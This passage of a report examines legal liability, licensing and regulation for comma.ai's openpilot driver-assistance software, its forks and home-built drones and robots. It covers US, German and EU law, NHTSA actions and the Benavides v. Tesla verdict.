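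US law limits what a company can exclude. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every state has adopted for sales of goods, courts presume that it is unconscionable to limit damages for personal injury from consumer goods. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US liability law, likewise states that disclaimers by sellers of new products do not block product liability claims for injuries. Meeker made the same point to IEEE Spectrum. The Civil Code of Louisiana, where two passengers died in February 2026, goes further by voiding any clause that excludes liability in advance for physically injuring the other party to a contract.

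comma.ai has a reasonable answer to some of this. The rules on selling goods clearly cover the $799 device, but the fault in this example was in software that the owner downloaded for free. Courts in many states also enforce waivers of ordinary negligence, for instance when people sign up for skydiving. If a court saw openpilot as a free program and the owner as an informed volunteer, the disclaimer might defeat a negligence claim. It would be much less likely to do so if the company had been grossly negligent, for example by releasing an update that it knew could steer cars into oncoming traffic.

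German law restricts such exclusions even further. Standard terms cannot exclude liability for negligently injuring someone, or for other damage caused by gross negligence. A court would strike out an overbroad clause rather than narrow it to what the law permits, and would apply the ordinary law instead. The total exclusion in the MIT licence would therefore probably have no effect in a consumer's injury claim.

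Ordinary law may still protect a developer who gives code away, because German lawyers often treat free software as a gift. A donor is generally liable only for harm caused intentionally or through gross negligence. In 1984, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this standard to a company that had given a farmer free potato pulp, which made his cattle ill. A hobbyist who publishes a fork for free could rely on the same rule. comma.ai would have a weaker argument, because it gives the software away to people who buy its device. EU product liability law bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to injured people.

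### The passenger and the stranger

Neither the friend in the passenger seat nor the stranger accepted a licence. Michael Overly, another of the lawyers who spoke to IEEE Spectrum, said that people outside the agreement could still sue for negligence if a malfunction injured them. They would have to prove their case, but comma.ai couldn't defeat it by pointing to a licence they had never seen.

The indemnity clause could let comma.ai recover from the owner what it has to pay the stranger. If the stranger won $2 million from comma.ai, the company could demand the whole sum from the owner, plus its legal costs. But it would still owe the stranger the full amount even if the owner couldn't pay. If the owner had only $100,000, comma.ai would have to pay the other $1.9 million itself.

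It is also doubtful that a court would enforce the clause in a case like this. Courts in many US states make one person pay for another's negligence only if the contract clearly provides for it. openpilot's clause covers claims from "any use of this software by user" but does not mention negligence by comma.ai. A judge might well refuse to make a car owner pay for a mistake the company made in training its network.

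comma.ai has also asked owners to answer for other people. In *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*, a forum thread, a fork author reproduces a letter from the company's lawyers that quotes its terms of service. Under those terms, a user must cover claims that arise from what anyone else does with openpilot through the user's device. An owner who lends the car to a friend would therefore promise to protect comma.ai from the consequences of the friend's driving. The terms also exclude any liability "if you choose to modify the software", even though comma.ai publishes the code so that people can modify it.

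The indemnity would be fairer if it applied only to harm that the user caused. An owner who turns off driver monitoring and falls asleep should not be able to leave comma.ai to pay all the damages. But the present wording also applies to an owner who did everything right.

### Which rules can comma.ai enforce?

Once comma.ai has released code under the MIT licence, it can't forbid people to change that code, but it can control its trademark, servers and recommendations. Its policy for forks, on the documentation page *Safety*, relies mainly on the trademark and servers.

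Fork authors may not weaken driver monitoring or the checks against excessive steering, acceleration and braking. If they change the safety code, they must give up the openpilot name and keep the full set of safety tests. All the tests must pass, including new ones that cover the changes. comma.ai bans fork authors who break these rules, and their users, from its servers.

comma.ai used to draw the line differently. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, it told fork authors to leave the panda's safety code alone. It also accepted forks that monitored either the driver's face or the hands on the wheel, as long as Tesla considered one of the two enough. The current policy is more realistic about the safety code, since adding a new make of car requires new safety rules. However, the fork's author normally writes the tests for those new rules. Someone who wrongly believes that a high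 steering limit is safe may write a test that confirms it.

The trademark is a weak tool for making software safer. The letter in *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code* went to a developer who was trying to make openpilot work in Ford vehicles. According to a supporter in the thread, Ford's lane-keeping system locked openpilot out after ten seconds. The developer got around this by sending the steering system a false speed of 7 mph when the truck might be travelling at 75, so the system accepted commands meant for automatic parking.

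The danger is easy to see. For a given steering angle, sideways acceleration grows roughly with the square of the speed:

(75 ÷ 7)² ≈ 115

A steering angle that is harmless in a car park would require about 115 times as much sideways acceleration on the motorway, and the tyres would lose their grip long before that. The developer said the fork had its own limits to prevent such commands, but also admitted switching off checks in the panda during development.

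comma.ai's lawyers called the practice unsafe, told the developer to stop using the company's names, and threatened to "pursue all available remedies" if anyone came to harm. The developer removed the names and objected to the rest. This is only the recipient's side of the story, but it shows how little the trademark can achieve. People could no longer mistake the fork for comma.ai's own work, which is worth something, but the code that sent the false speed did not have to change.

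The company now supports several Ford models itself, including the F-150 truck. A safer official version may do more to keep owners away from a risky fork than a letter from a lawyer.

### How forks present the rules

Fork authors can also help enforce the rules. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* forbids code that weakens driver monitoring, keeps controlling the car's speed after the driver brakes, or automatically turns speed control back on when the driver releases the brake. Anyone who breaks these rules faces a ban from both comma.ai's and sunnypilot's channels.

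The brake pedal rules cover acceleration and braking but not steering, so a fork could keep steering after the driver brakes and still comply. Some drivers find this convenient, but others may expect the brake to switch everything off, as it does in openpilot.

Apilot, a fork used mainly in Hyundai and Kia cars, tells its users that comma.ai has put it on a list of "Bad/Unsafe Forks". It suggests that changes to driver monitoring and convenience features are the likely reason. It also says that comma.ai will ban any device that uploads data while running Apilot, that users are responsible for accidents, and that anyone with doubts should install the official version.

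The rest of the instructions, from about 2023, help explain comma.ai's concern. One setting turns cruise control on when the driver releases the brake, which is close to what sunnypilot forbids. Another turns it on when the driver presses the accelerator more than 60 percent of the way down. In some cars, installing the fork disables the factory emergency braking unless the user does extra wiring.

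A blunt warning like this is far more useful to an owner than a paragraph of legal text in capitals. It would also make it harder for the owner to claim ignorance after a crash. But it doesn't make the fork safer for anyone else, and the fork's author still chose to publish the features. The page also keeps comma.ai's indemnity clause, so on paper, users of a fork that comma.ai considers unsafe must still cover comma.ai's losses.

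### What a ban does to crash data

Banning a user doesn't stop their car from running openpilot, because the software runs on the device and can drive without comma.ai's servers. The banned owner mainly loses online services such as access to stored drives.

comma.ai may lose something more important. The driving data that openpilot normally uploads include video of the road, the messages on the car's network and the car's position. Apilot says in its Korean instructions that banned devices upload nothing, even when they are connected. After a crash, comma.ai would then have no recording unless somebody recovered the device and read its memory.

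These are some of the cars investigators most need information about. IT之家 reports that NHTSA suspects forks were running in some of the five crashes under investigation, including at least one of the fatal ones. NHTSA also warns that a company's access to crash data may affect how many crashes it reports, and that companies differ widely in what their vehicles record and transmit. A ban could therefore make comma.ai's crash record look better without making its cars safer, if the company stopped receiving data from the riskiest forks.

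Comma.ai may have good reasons for bans. Recordings from a fork that drives badly could spoil its training data, and it may not want to provide services to people who switch off safety features. But it could refuse those services and exclude the recordings from training while still accepting data from suspected crashes.

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make clear that a company able to receive data from its vehicles has a duty to identify and report crashes. Such a rule would need to cover devices that the company bans from sending it data. Otherwise a company could avoid the duty by banning the devices that worry it most.

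### Could a licence forbid dangerous uses?

comma.ai could write a licence that forbade weakening driver monitoring, but openpilot would then no longer be open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves licences, maintains the Open Source Definition. Under its sixth criterion, a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor". A ban on driving on public roads would break this rule, and so would a ban on weapons. ArduPilot's developers therefore state their opposition to weapons outside the licence.

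openpilot's "research purposes only" would break it too if it were a condition of the licence. Since the MIT licence lets people use the code "without restriction", the phrase probably works only as a warning.

The rule is practical because a robot may contain hundreds of open-source packages, and its builder could hardly check a different list of forbidden uses for each one. Vague conditions cause trouble even when nobody objects to their aim. The original licence for the software tools for JSON, a text format for exchanging data, requires that people use them "for Good, not Evil". Several open-source organisations refuse to accept code under that licence because nobody can say exactly what it forbids.

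Some AI developers accept this drawback and restrict how people may use their models. Since 2022, a family of licences called RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses) has let people use and modify AI models except for a list of harmful purposes. Anyone who passes on a modified model must include the same restrictions. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama language models forbids using them to operate transportation technologies or heavy machinery in ways that risk death or injury.

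Such terms give a developer grounds to end a user's permission or sue. They also discourage prohibited uses by companies that have lawyers and care about their reputations. They are much less likely to affect a hobbyist who runs a model at home, because the developer will probably never find out what the hobbyist does with it. A stranger injured by the system usually can't enforce the licence, because they aren't a party to it. It's unsettled whether copyright protects the numbers that make up a trained model. If it doesn't, the developer may have no claim against someone who got the model from a third party. A restrictive licence might therefore do little to prevent a crash but still help the developer argue that someone else was at fault.

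### Should the hardware be locked?

A manufacturer can also enforce its rules technically, by digitally signing each official version of the software and building the device to run only those versions. The MIT, BSD and Apache licences allow this, so the licence on openpilot's own code would let comma.ai lock its device, and a company could lock a drone that runs PX4.

GPLv3 mostly forbids companies from preventing buyers of consumer products from installing modified software. A company that sells camera drones with ArduPilot to hobbyists must give buyers whatever they need to install a modified version, including any keys. It doesn't have to support the modified version or honour a warranty on it. The company may also store the software in memory that nobody can change, including the company itself, but it could then never fix a bug. The rule does not cover products meant only for industry.

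Many people want cars locked against modification. In *We Are Alarmed to Learn That People Are Installing DIY Self-Driving "Mods"*, Landymore (2026) collects their reactions to a video a man posted of his Tesla driving with a comma four and sunnypilot after his subscription to Tesla's own system ended. The writer Cairo Smith replied, "You do not get mods on the freeway", which got more likes than the video. Another person imagined dying in a crash because of a careless change to a little-known program.

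The objection is a good one, although the number of likes is not evidence about safety. People in nearby cars bear part of the risk and have no say in which software the owner installs. A lock would stop most casual users from weakening the driver monitoring and make it easier to establish which version was running after a crash.

There are good reasons not to lock everything. Owners of a locked device depend on its maker for repairs and may be stuck with a known fault if the company closes. Independent researchers would find it harder to test the software on real devices. Locked systems such as Ford's BlueCruise have also crashed. A determined owner could also get around the lock, because *openpilot Documentation* says openpilot can run on other hardware, though with more work.

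The best approach is probably to lock only the panda's limits, the response to the brake pedal and the driver monitoring. Owners could still change the driving model, the display and most other features. Wireless routers provide a precedent. In 2016, the US communications regulator settled a case with the manufacturer TP-Link over routers that could exceed the permitted radio power. In the settlement, TP-Link agreed to look for ways to let owners install open-source software while preventing them from breaking the radio limits.

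A partial lock would be harder to build for openpilot, because the driver monitoring runs on the main computer with the rest of the software. Developers who add new makes of car would also need comma.ai to approve and sign their safety rules. This would take the company a lot of work, and each signature would be evidence that it had checked the rules and thought them safe. That evidence would make it harder for comma.ai to argue that the user alone was responsible, which may be one reason it hasn't offered to sign them.

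## What do safety regulations require of sellers, builders and owners?

In the United States, nobody has to approve openpilot before an owner drives with it. Federal vehicle rules apply mainly to businesses, and an owner who installs the software at home falls outside most of them. Aviation regulators require more of people who build their own machines, but they mostly limit where home-built drones may fly and don't test the software. The European Union is phasing in product rules that cover some open software, with large exceptions for cars, aircraft and code that people give away.

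### The letter about the comma one

In September 2016, comma.ai announced the comma one, a $999 device that would steer certain Hondas and Acuras and control their speed. NHTSA responded on 27 October with a letter and a special order, which is a formal demand for information. The company had until 10 November to answer 15 questions, and it risked a fine of up to $21,000 for each day it was late.

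Tatarevic's *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* goes through all the questions that NHTSA asked comma.ai about its device, the comma one. The agency asked how owners would install and use the device. It also asked on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather the device was safe, and what tests supported those answers. It asked what comma.ai had done to stop the device from interfering with the rest of the car, and what would happen if an owner installed it in a car that the company didn't support. Other questions were about the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which new cars must meet. Two questions concerned the rear-view mirror, which the standards require and which the comma one would have replaced.

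In the letter, NHTSA encouraged comma.ai to delay sales of the product "unless and until you can ensure it is safe". It did not order the company to cancel the product or to prove by the deadline that it met every standard. However, according to Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016), the agency also warned that it could prohibit the sale if it found the device defective.

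Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day and complained that NHTSA had opened with threats. Tatarevic thought comma.ai could have answered the agency's questions in a day. That seems optimistic, because several questions required test evidence and Hotz had to sign the answers under oath, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation*. Still, a company that planned to sell such a device before the end of the year should already have had most of that evidence.

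Comma.ai had argued that its device took no responsibility away from the driver. NHTSA's most important point was that this argument was insufficient, because of the "high likelihood that some drivers" would use the device for more than its intended purpose (quoted in Crowe, 2016, *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit*). The Missouri driver who reportedly fell asleep would be an example, if openpilot was engaged.

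On 30 November 2016, comma.ai published openpilot for free, along with plans for people to build their own device, called the comma neo. NHTSA had no comment, according to Korosec (2016), in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*. Electrek reported that Hotz thought the agency's rules applied only to products for sale. He described publishing the plans as "a whole lot more like free speech", according to Webber (2016), in *American start-up Comma.ai releases open-source autonomous driving kit*.

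### Does free software escape the rules?

Hotz's argument was weaker than it sounded. A month before the letter, NHTSA (2016) had published guidance that treats software, including aftermarket updates, as motor vehicle equipment. The legal definition covers parts "manufactured or sold" to improve a vehicle, so a part may count as equipment even if nobody sells it. But the guidance is the agency's view, not a binding rule, and no court seems to have decided whether free code on GitHub counts. The question matters less for comma.ai now that it sells a device, but it still matters for fork authors who sell nothing.

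A manufacturer of vehicle equipment must tell NHTSA about safety defects, and the agency can order a recall. NHTSA considers equipment defective if it fails more than a trivial number of times in normal operation, which includes reasonably foreseeable misuse by owners. comma.ai therefore can't end the current federal investigation just by showing that drivers ignored its instructions. The agency doesn't have to find the cause of the failures, which helps when they come from a neural network and may be impossible to trace. If engineers do know the cause, such as a coding error, the equipment can be defective before it has failed on the road.

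These duties mostly begin after the sale. US manufacturers certify their own products, and no federal standard specifies how a Level 2 system must steer, respond to obstacles or monitor the driver. After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for such systems. NHTSA had not responded by late June 2026, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington.

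NHTSA can act quickly against a simple product. In June 2018 it sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company selling the Autopilot Buddy, a device that stopped Tesla cars from warning drivers who took their hands off the wheel. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) described such aftermarket devices as motor vehicle equipment that NHTSA regulates. The agency gave the company until 29 June, ten days after the announcement, to certify that it had ended all US marketing, sales and distribution.

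An openpilot fork with weaker driver monitoring can have much the same effect, but its author may have no sales to stop. NHTSA doesn't appear to have sent a fork author a similar letter. If it did and the author complied, others could keep sharing copies of the code.

### The rule against disabling safety equipment

Federal law forbids manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly making safety equipment inoperative (49 U.S.C. 30122; U.S. Code, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative*, 2023). A repair business is one that offers repairs to the public for payment.

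The rule does not cover owners because Congress did not list them. NHTSA confirmed in one letter that people may modify their own vehicles without breaking the rule, though the agency advised them not to make their cars less safe and to check state law. An older letter treats companies that modify their own fleets in their own workshops the same way, so a delivery firm could probably fit openpilot to all its vans without breaking the rule.

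A garage breaks the rule if it accepts payment for an installation that it knows will disable a feature required by a federal standard. The owner could do the same work without breaking the rule, and a friend who helps for free probably could too. According to another NHTSA letter, makers of aftermarket equipment must not install a product that takes a car out of compliance. But comma.ai leaves the installation to the owner, so this prohibition may not apply to the company either.

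The rule is also limited to features that were installed to comply with a federal standard. Automatic emergency braking is not due to become mandatory in new cars until September 2029, under a standard that NHTSA adopted in 2024. Until then, even a paid installer could probably disconnect it without breaking this rule.

Congress is considering an exception for carmakers. The SELF DRIVE Act would let a manufacturer temporarily disable controls meant for a human driver while an automated system does all the driving. For example, the steering wheel could be disabled so that a passenger's knee pressing against it wouldn't steer the car. A January discussion draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026) allowed this only if a human could rapidly regain control. The version introduced in Congress in February drops that condition.

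This would change little for openpilot, because the exception applies only to systems at Level 3 or above. The bill would not add owners to the list either. The January draft does require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. This requirement also covers Level 3 systems that companies sell for installation in existing cars. It could apply to comma.ai if the company ever sold openpilot as a system that drives without supervision.

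A House subcommittee forwarded the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), and it was still pending in late June. A companion bill does mention Level 2 (partly automated) cars. Its text, in U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), would set up a working group on teaching consumers how these cars differ from self-driving ones.

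Germany is much stricter with owners. Under section 19 of its vehicle licensing regulations, a car loses its operating permit if someone changes it in a way likely to endanger other road users. The owner then can't drive it on public roads, except on trips needed to get a new permit. The permit stays valid if the added part has its own approval, though in some cases an inspector must also check the installation. Someone who connected openpilot to the steering without such an approval would probably lose the permit, even if they did the work carefully. Enforcement may be difficult, though, because an owner can unplug the device before an inspection.

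### Home-built aircraft and drones

Americans can legally fly aeroplanes they build at home. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires amateurs to have done most of the fabrication and assembly, purely for their own education or recreation. An inspector examines the aircraft and the builder's records before the first flight. The FAA then restricts the aircraft to a test area away from dense population, normally without passengers. These restrictions typically last for 40 flight hours, or 25 if the engine and propeller are a certified combination. Builders can also complete a set of test tasks instead of flying a fixed number of hours.

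The majority rule stops companies from avoiding certification by selling almost finished aircraft to supposed amateurs. comma.ai's customers would clearly fail an equivalent test for cars, since they plug in a finished device and download finished software. A test period for cars could catch a crooked mount or a loose connector. But 40 hours at 60 mph is 2,400 miles, far too few to reveal a fault that causes one crash in a million miles.

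Drone builders usually face no inspection. In the US, people who fly for fun must keep the drone in sight, stay below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace and pass a free online test. They must also follow the safety guidelines of a recognised flying organisation, which are the source of most advice about distance from people. A drone above 250 grams needs registration and remote identification, a radio signal that gives its identity and position. Home builders don't have to meet the FAA's production standards for remote identification, but they must attach a separate broadcast module or fly at an approved site. Stricter rules apply to drones that weigh 55 pounds (25 kg) or more.

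In the EU, what a home-built drone may do without special authorisation depends mainly on its weight:

- Below 250 grams and with a top speed under 19 metres per second, it may fly over individual bystanders but not over crowds.
- Up to 25 kg, it must stay away from uninvolved people and at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

Both kinds must stay in sight and below 120 metres. They generally don't need remote identification, although a country can require it in particular zones.

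Weight matters because it determines how much energy the drone carries into a collision. At the speed limit for the lighter group:

energy = ½ × 0.25 kg × (19 m/s)² ≈ 45 joules

A 25 kg drone at the same speed carries 100 times as much.

Under the EU rules, someone who builds a drone from parts bought at several shops counts as a private builder, but someone who assembles a complete kit does not. The kit's manufacturer has to meet the technical requirements for drones on the market.

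Neither set of rules requires anyone to check a hobbyist's geofence or return height. The regulators rely on keeping drones away from people, so that one with bad settings is more likely to fall on an empty field. This approach can't work for cars, because they have to share the road with other people.

### European rules for software and robots

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that can connect to other devices or networks. Its main duties apply to products placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years, and add the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU rules. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning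 within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

A hobbyist who publishes a drone program without making money from it is not a manufacturer under the Act. An organisation that gives sustained support to open software intended for commercial use can be an "open-source software steward". The Dronecode Foundation, which hosts PX4, appears to be one. Stewards need a written cybersecurity policy, must cooperate with authorities and must report some vulnerabilities. They don't need a CE mark, and authorities can't fine them for breaking the Act.

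A company that sells a drone running PX4 has the full duties of a manufacturer, including for open-source parts it did not write. The author of a fork can also become a manufacturer by making a substantial modification, one that affects the product's security or intended purpose, and then supplying the product commercially.

The Act excludes medical devices, certified aviation products and products under the EU's vehicle safety rules. It is unclear whether the vehicle exclusion covers an add-on such as the comma four. In any case, the Act deals with cybersecurity and doesn't require anyone to test how well the software drives.

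The Machinery Regulation is more relevant to robot arms. From 20 January 2027, it replaces an older directive that already requires manufacturers to assess risks, write instructions and add the CE mark. The regulation expressly covers software that performs a safety function and is sold separately, such as a program that stops an arm when a hand comes too close. LeRobot's ordinary control code does not perform one. The regulation excludes road vehicles under type-approval rules, aircraft as means of transport, and machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories.

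It defines a manufacturer to include anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use. Read literally, this means someone who builds a robot arm from scratch at home must carry out a risk assessment and affix a CE mark. Oddly, a non-professional who substantially modifies their own machine for their own use is exempt. Authorities are unlikely to pursue the owner of a weak desktop arm, but the wording gives builders more duties than most probably realise.

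The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't apply if somebody supplies the system as high-risk AI or uses it for a prohibited practice, or if the system falls under the Act's transparency duties, for example because it interacts with people. Developers of open general-purpose models can also skip some of the technical documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

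The EU AI Act treats an AI system in a product as high-risk mainly when the system performs a safety function and the product needs an outside assessment. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, the duties for high-risk AI in products start on 2 August 2028. The duties for high-risk uses the Act lists separately, such as hiring, start on 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports both dates.

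The Act leaves most requirements for cars and drones to vehicle and aviation law, and it places no duties on people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes. It therefore adds almost no requirements for someone who drives with openpilot or flies a home-built drone.

### Who owes what before first use

The table leaves out duties that begin only after a fault or crash, such as recalls.

| Party | Duty before first use | Does an outsider check? |
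|---|---|---|
| Vendor of a driver-assistance device, US | Certify that it meets any federal standard that covers it | No |
| Garage that installs the device for payment, US | Keep federally required safety equipment working | No |
| Owner who installs it at home, US | None under the federal rule on disabling equipment; state law may add some | Not at federal level |
| Owner who modifies a car, Germany | Use an approved part or get a new operating permit | Often |
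| Amateur aircraft builder, US | Do most of the work and pass an inspection; test flights come before normal use | Yes |
| Recreational drone builder, above 250 g, US | Register, pass an online test, add remote identification or use an approved site | No |
| Drone builder, 250 g to 25 kg, EU | Register, pass an online test, choose a site far enough from people | No |
| Vendor of a connected product, EU, from December 2027 | Assess cybersecurity risks, plan updates, add the CE mark | Only for some products |
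| Open-source software steward, EU, from December 2027 | Have a written cybersecurity policy | No |
| Vendor of a robot arm, EU | Assess risks, write instructions, add the CE mark | Only for some machines |
| Author of a free, non-commercial fork | Usually none in the EU; unsettled in the US for car software | No |

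## Who is liable in the United States when a self-assembled system hurts someone?

After an openpilot crash, the driver is usually the easiest person to sue. The next most likely defendant is comma.ai, because it sells the device, writes the software and designs the connection to each car. Claims against volunteer developers, fork authors and carmakers are harder to win. These are predictions based on other cases. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public civil suit against comma.ai over a crash, and it is unclear whether anyone has sued a fork author. Victims in most states have at least two years to sue, so the absence of suits means little so far.

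Most of the relevant law is state law, and the same crash could end differently in Florida, California and Louisiana.

### The driver

A driver who uses Level 2 assistance must still take reasonable care, which includes supervising the system. A driver who falls asleep or searches for a phone is almost certainly negligent, even if the software was steering. In many states, breaking a traffic law counts as negligence in itself, which makes the victim's case easier to prove.

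An owner can also be negligent before the car moves, for example by choosing a fork that doesn't monitor the driver. If a friend is driving, the owner may be liable for a bad installation and for lending the car without explaining openpilot. In Florida, car owners are generally liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with their permission.

A hobbyist who flies a home-built drone normally faces only negligence claims. But a few states hold aircraft owners liable for damage on the ground even without proof that they were careless, and a drone might count as an aircraft.

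### Benavides v. Tesla

The best evidence of how a jury might divide the blame between a driver and a company comes from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. He pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, overriding the cruise control's 45 mph limit while the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both were standing beside the SUV.

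McGee admitted that he hadn't been watching the road. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV. It sounded no warning and never used its emergency brakes. Autopilot had also locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot back on.

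The victims' side argued that Autopilot had three design defects. Drivers could use it on roads for which Tesla had not designed it, it didn't use a camera to check their attention, and its automatic braking ignored obstacles outside the lane. Florida courts have two tests for such claims:

- Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or reasonably foreseeable use.
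- Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom rejected this before the trial, because an injury can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially. She did dismiss the claims for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, as Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters.

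In August 2025, the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla:

| Award | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate, compensation | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo, compensation | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

McGee's share of the compensation is $86.4 million. He had settled separately with the victims' side, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). He was not a defendant, so the verdict does not require him to pay that share (The Express Tribune, 2025). Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share. In a state with joint liability, Tesla might have owed the full $129 million in compensation.

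Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page still listed the case as pending in August, and no ruling seems to have followed.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the 33 percent. Florida's attorney general, supported by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court multiplies only Tesla's share, that gives:

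3 × $42.6 million ≈ $128 million

Tesla would then owe about $170 million in total. If the court multiplies the full $129 million instead, the limit is $387 million and the award stands.

### Was it fair to blame Tesla?

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because McGee had his foot on the accelerator. It also warned that such verdicts would discourage companies from adding safety features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false braking, which could lead to rear-end collisions.

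This answers the complaint about braking well but the complaint about lockouts poorly. One of the victims' experts suggested disabling automatic steering for a week after three forced disengagements, which would have required no new sensor. The victims also said General Motors was already limiting its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. Their case is weaker on causation, because their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot.

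### What the verdict means for comma.ai

comma.ai's marketing could hurt it in court even if the driver never saw it. Tesla had argued that it didn't need to warn anyone about something as obvious as the danger of not watching the road. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that this might not be obvious to an ordinary consumer, given the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's public claims. There was no evidence that McGee had seen Tesla's commercial, but for this question it didn't matter. A jury could similarly consider comma.ai's "hands free driving" and its claim that the software can drive for hours without intervention.

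comma.ai would have some advantages over Tesla. It monitors drivers with a camera, which Tesla's critics wanted, and it specifically warns about stationary vehicles. But Tesla could say that its emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for an SUV parked off the road. The five crashes under federal investigation all involved vehicles in the same lane.

Tesla also had records of McGee's lockouts and did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. openpilot uploads driving data by default, so a victim's lawyer would probably ask whether comma.ai knew that the driver kept ignoring warnings, and what the company did in response.

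Other courts don't have to follow a Florida jury, however, and the appeal could still change the result. Tesla sold a finished car with Autopilot in it, so the outcome did not depend on whether free software is a product or who had joined the parts together. A similar verdict might also cost comma.ai less, because Louisiana, where two of the three known deaths happened, generally doesn't allow punitive damages in product cases.

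Two newer suits in Texas, both at an early stage, show how much liability depends on what the driver did. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house near Houston and killed Martha Avila, who was inside. Her family sued the driver for negligence and Tesla for design defects and failure to warn, according to The Next Web's *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (2026). Tesla says the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down and reached 73 mph. If that is true, Tesla has a much stronger defence than it had against McGee's victims.

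In the other suit, the injured person is the driver. Justine Saint Amour says her Cybertruck drove straight at a concrete barrier on an overpass and she took over too late, according to Electrek's *Tesla Cybertruck owner sues over FSD crash, alleges 'negligent' retention of Musk*. She claims Tesla's driver monitoring was inadequate and the name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading. Under Texas law, a plaintiff who bears more than half of the responsibility cannot recover damages. An openpilot owner who sued comma.ai in Texas would face the same rule, as well as the licence terms.

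### Liability for parts

comma.ai could argue that it sells only a part and that the owner built the system. The usual rule for such cases is in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A company that sells a part is liable for an injury caused by the finished product in two situations:

1. The part itself was defective, and the defect caused the injury.
2. The seller substantially participated in integrating the part into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and this defect caused the injury.

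The rule protects suppliers who can't know how customers will use their parts. A shop that sells a drone builder a motor without defects isn't liable merely because the builder tuned the drone badly. Even giving general technical advice about the motor wouldn't normally count as substantial participation.

comma.ai does much more than that. It makes a harness for each group of cars, writes the installation guide, approves the safety rules for supported models and publishes the software that sends the commands. The owner physically connects the parts, but comma.ai has made almost all of the design decisions. A court could therefore easily find that it participated substantially, at least when the owner uses a supported car and the official software.

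Liability is harder to determine when an owner installs a fork. Two court decisions about asbestos on warships are relevant because they also involved parts that someone other than the original manufacturer added later.

In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the family of a US Navy sailor sued companies that had supplied valves and pumps for his ship. He had died of a cancer linked to asbestos, but the asbestos came from other companies' insulation and replacement parts. California's Supreme Court ruled for the suppliers, holding that a manufacturer isn't liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination.

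The US Supreme Court was less generous to suppliers in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). It held that a manufacturer must warn about a part added later if three conditions are met:

- its product requires that part
- it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise this

The comma four meets the first condition in one sense, since it can't control a car until somebody installs driving software. But it doesn't require FrogPilot or any other fork, because it also runs openpilot. comma.ai could also argue that it warns users about the danger in its documentation. The company would probably have a duty to warn about driver-assistance software in general, but not about every feature a fork author might add.

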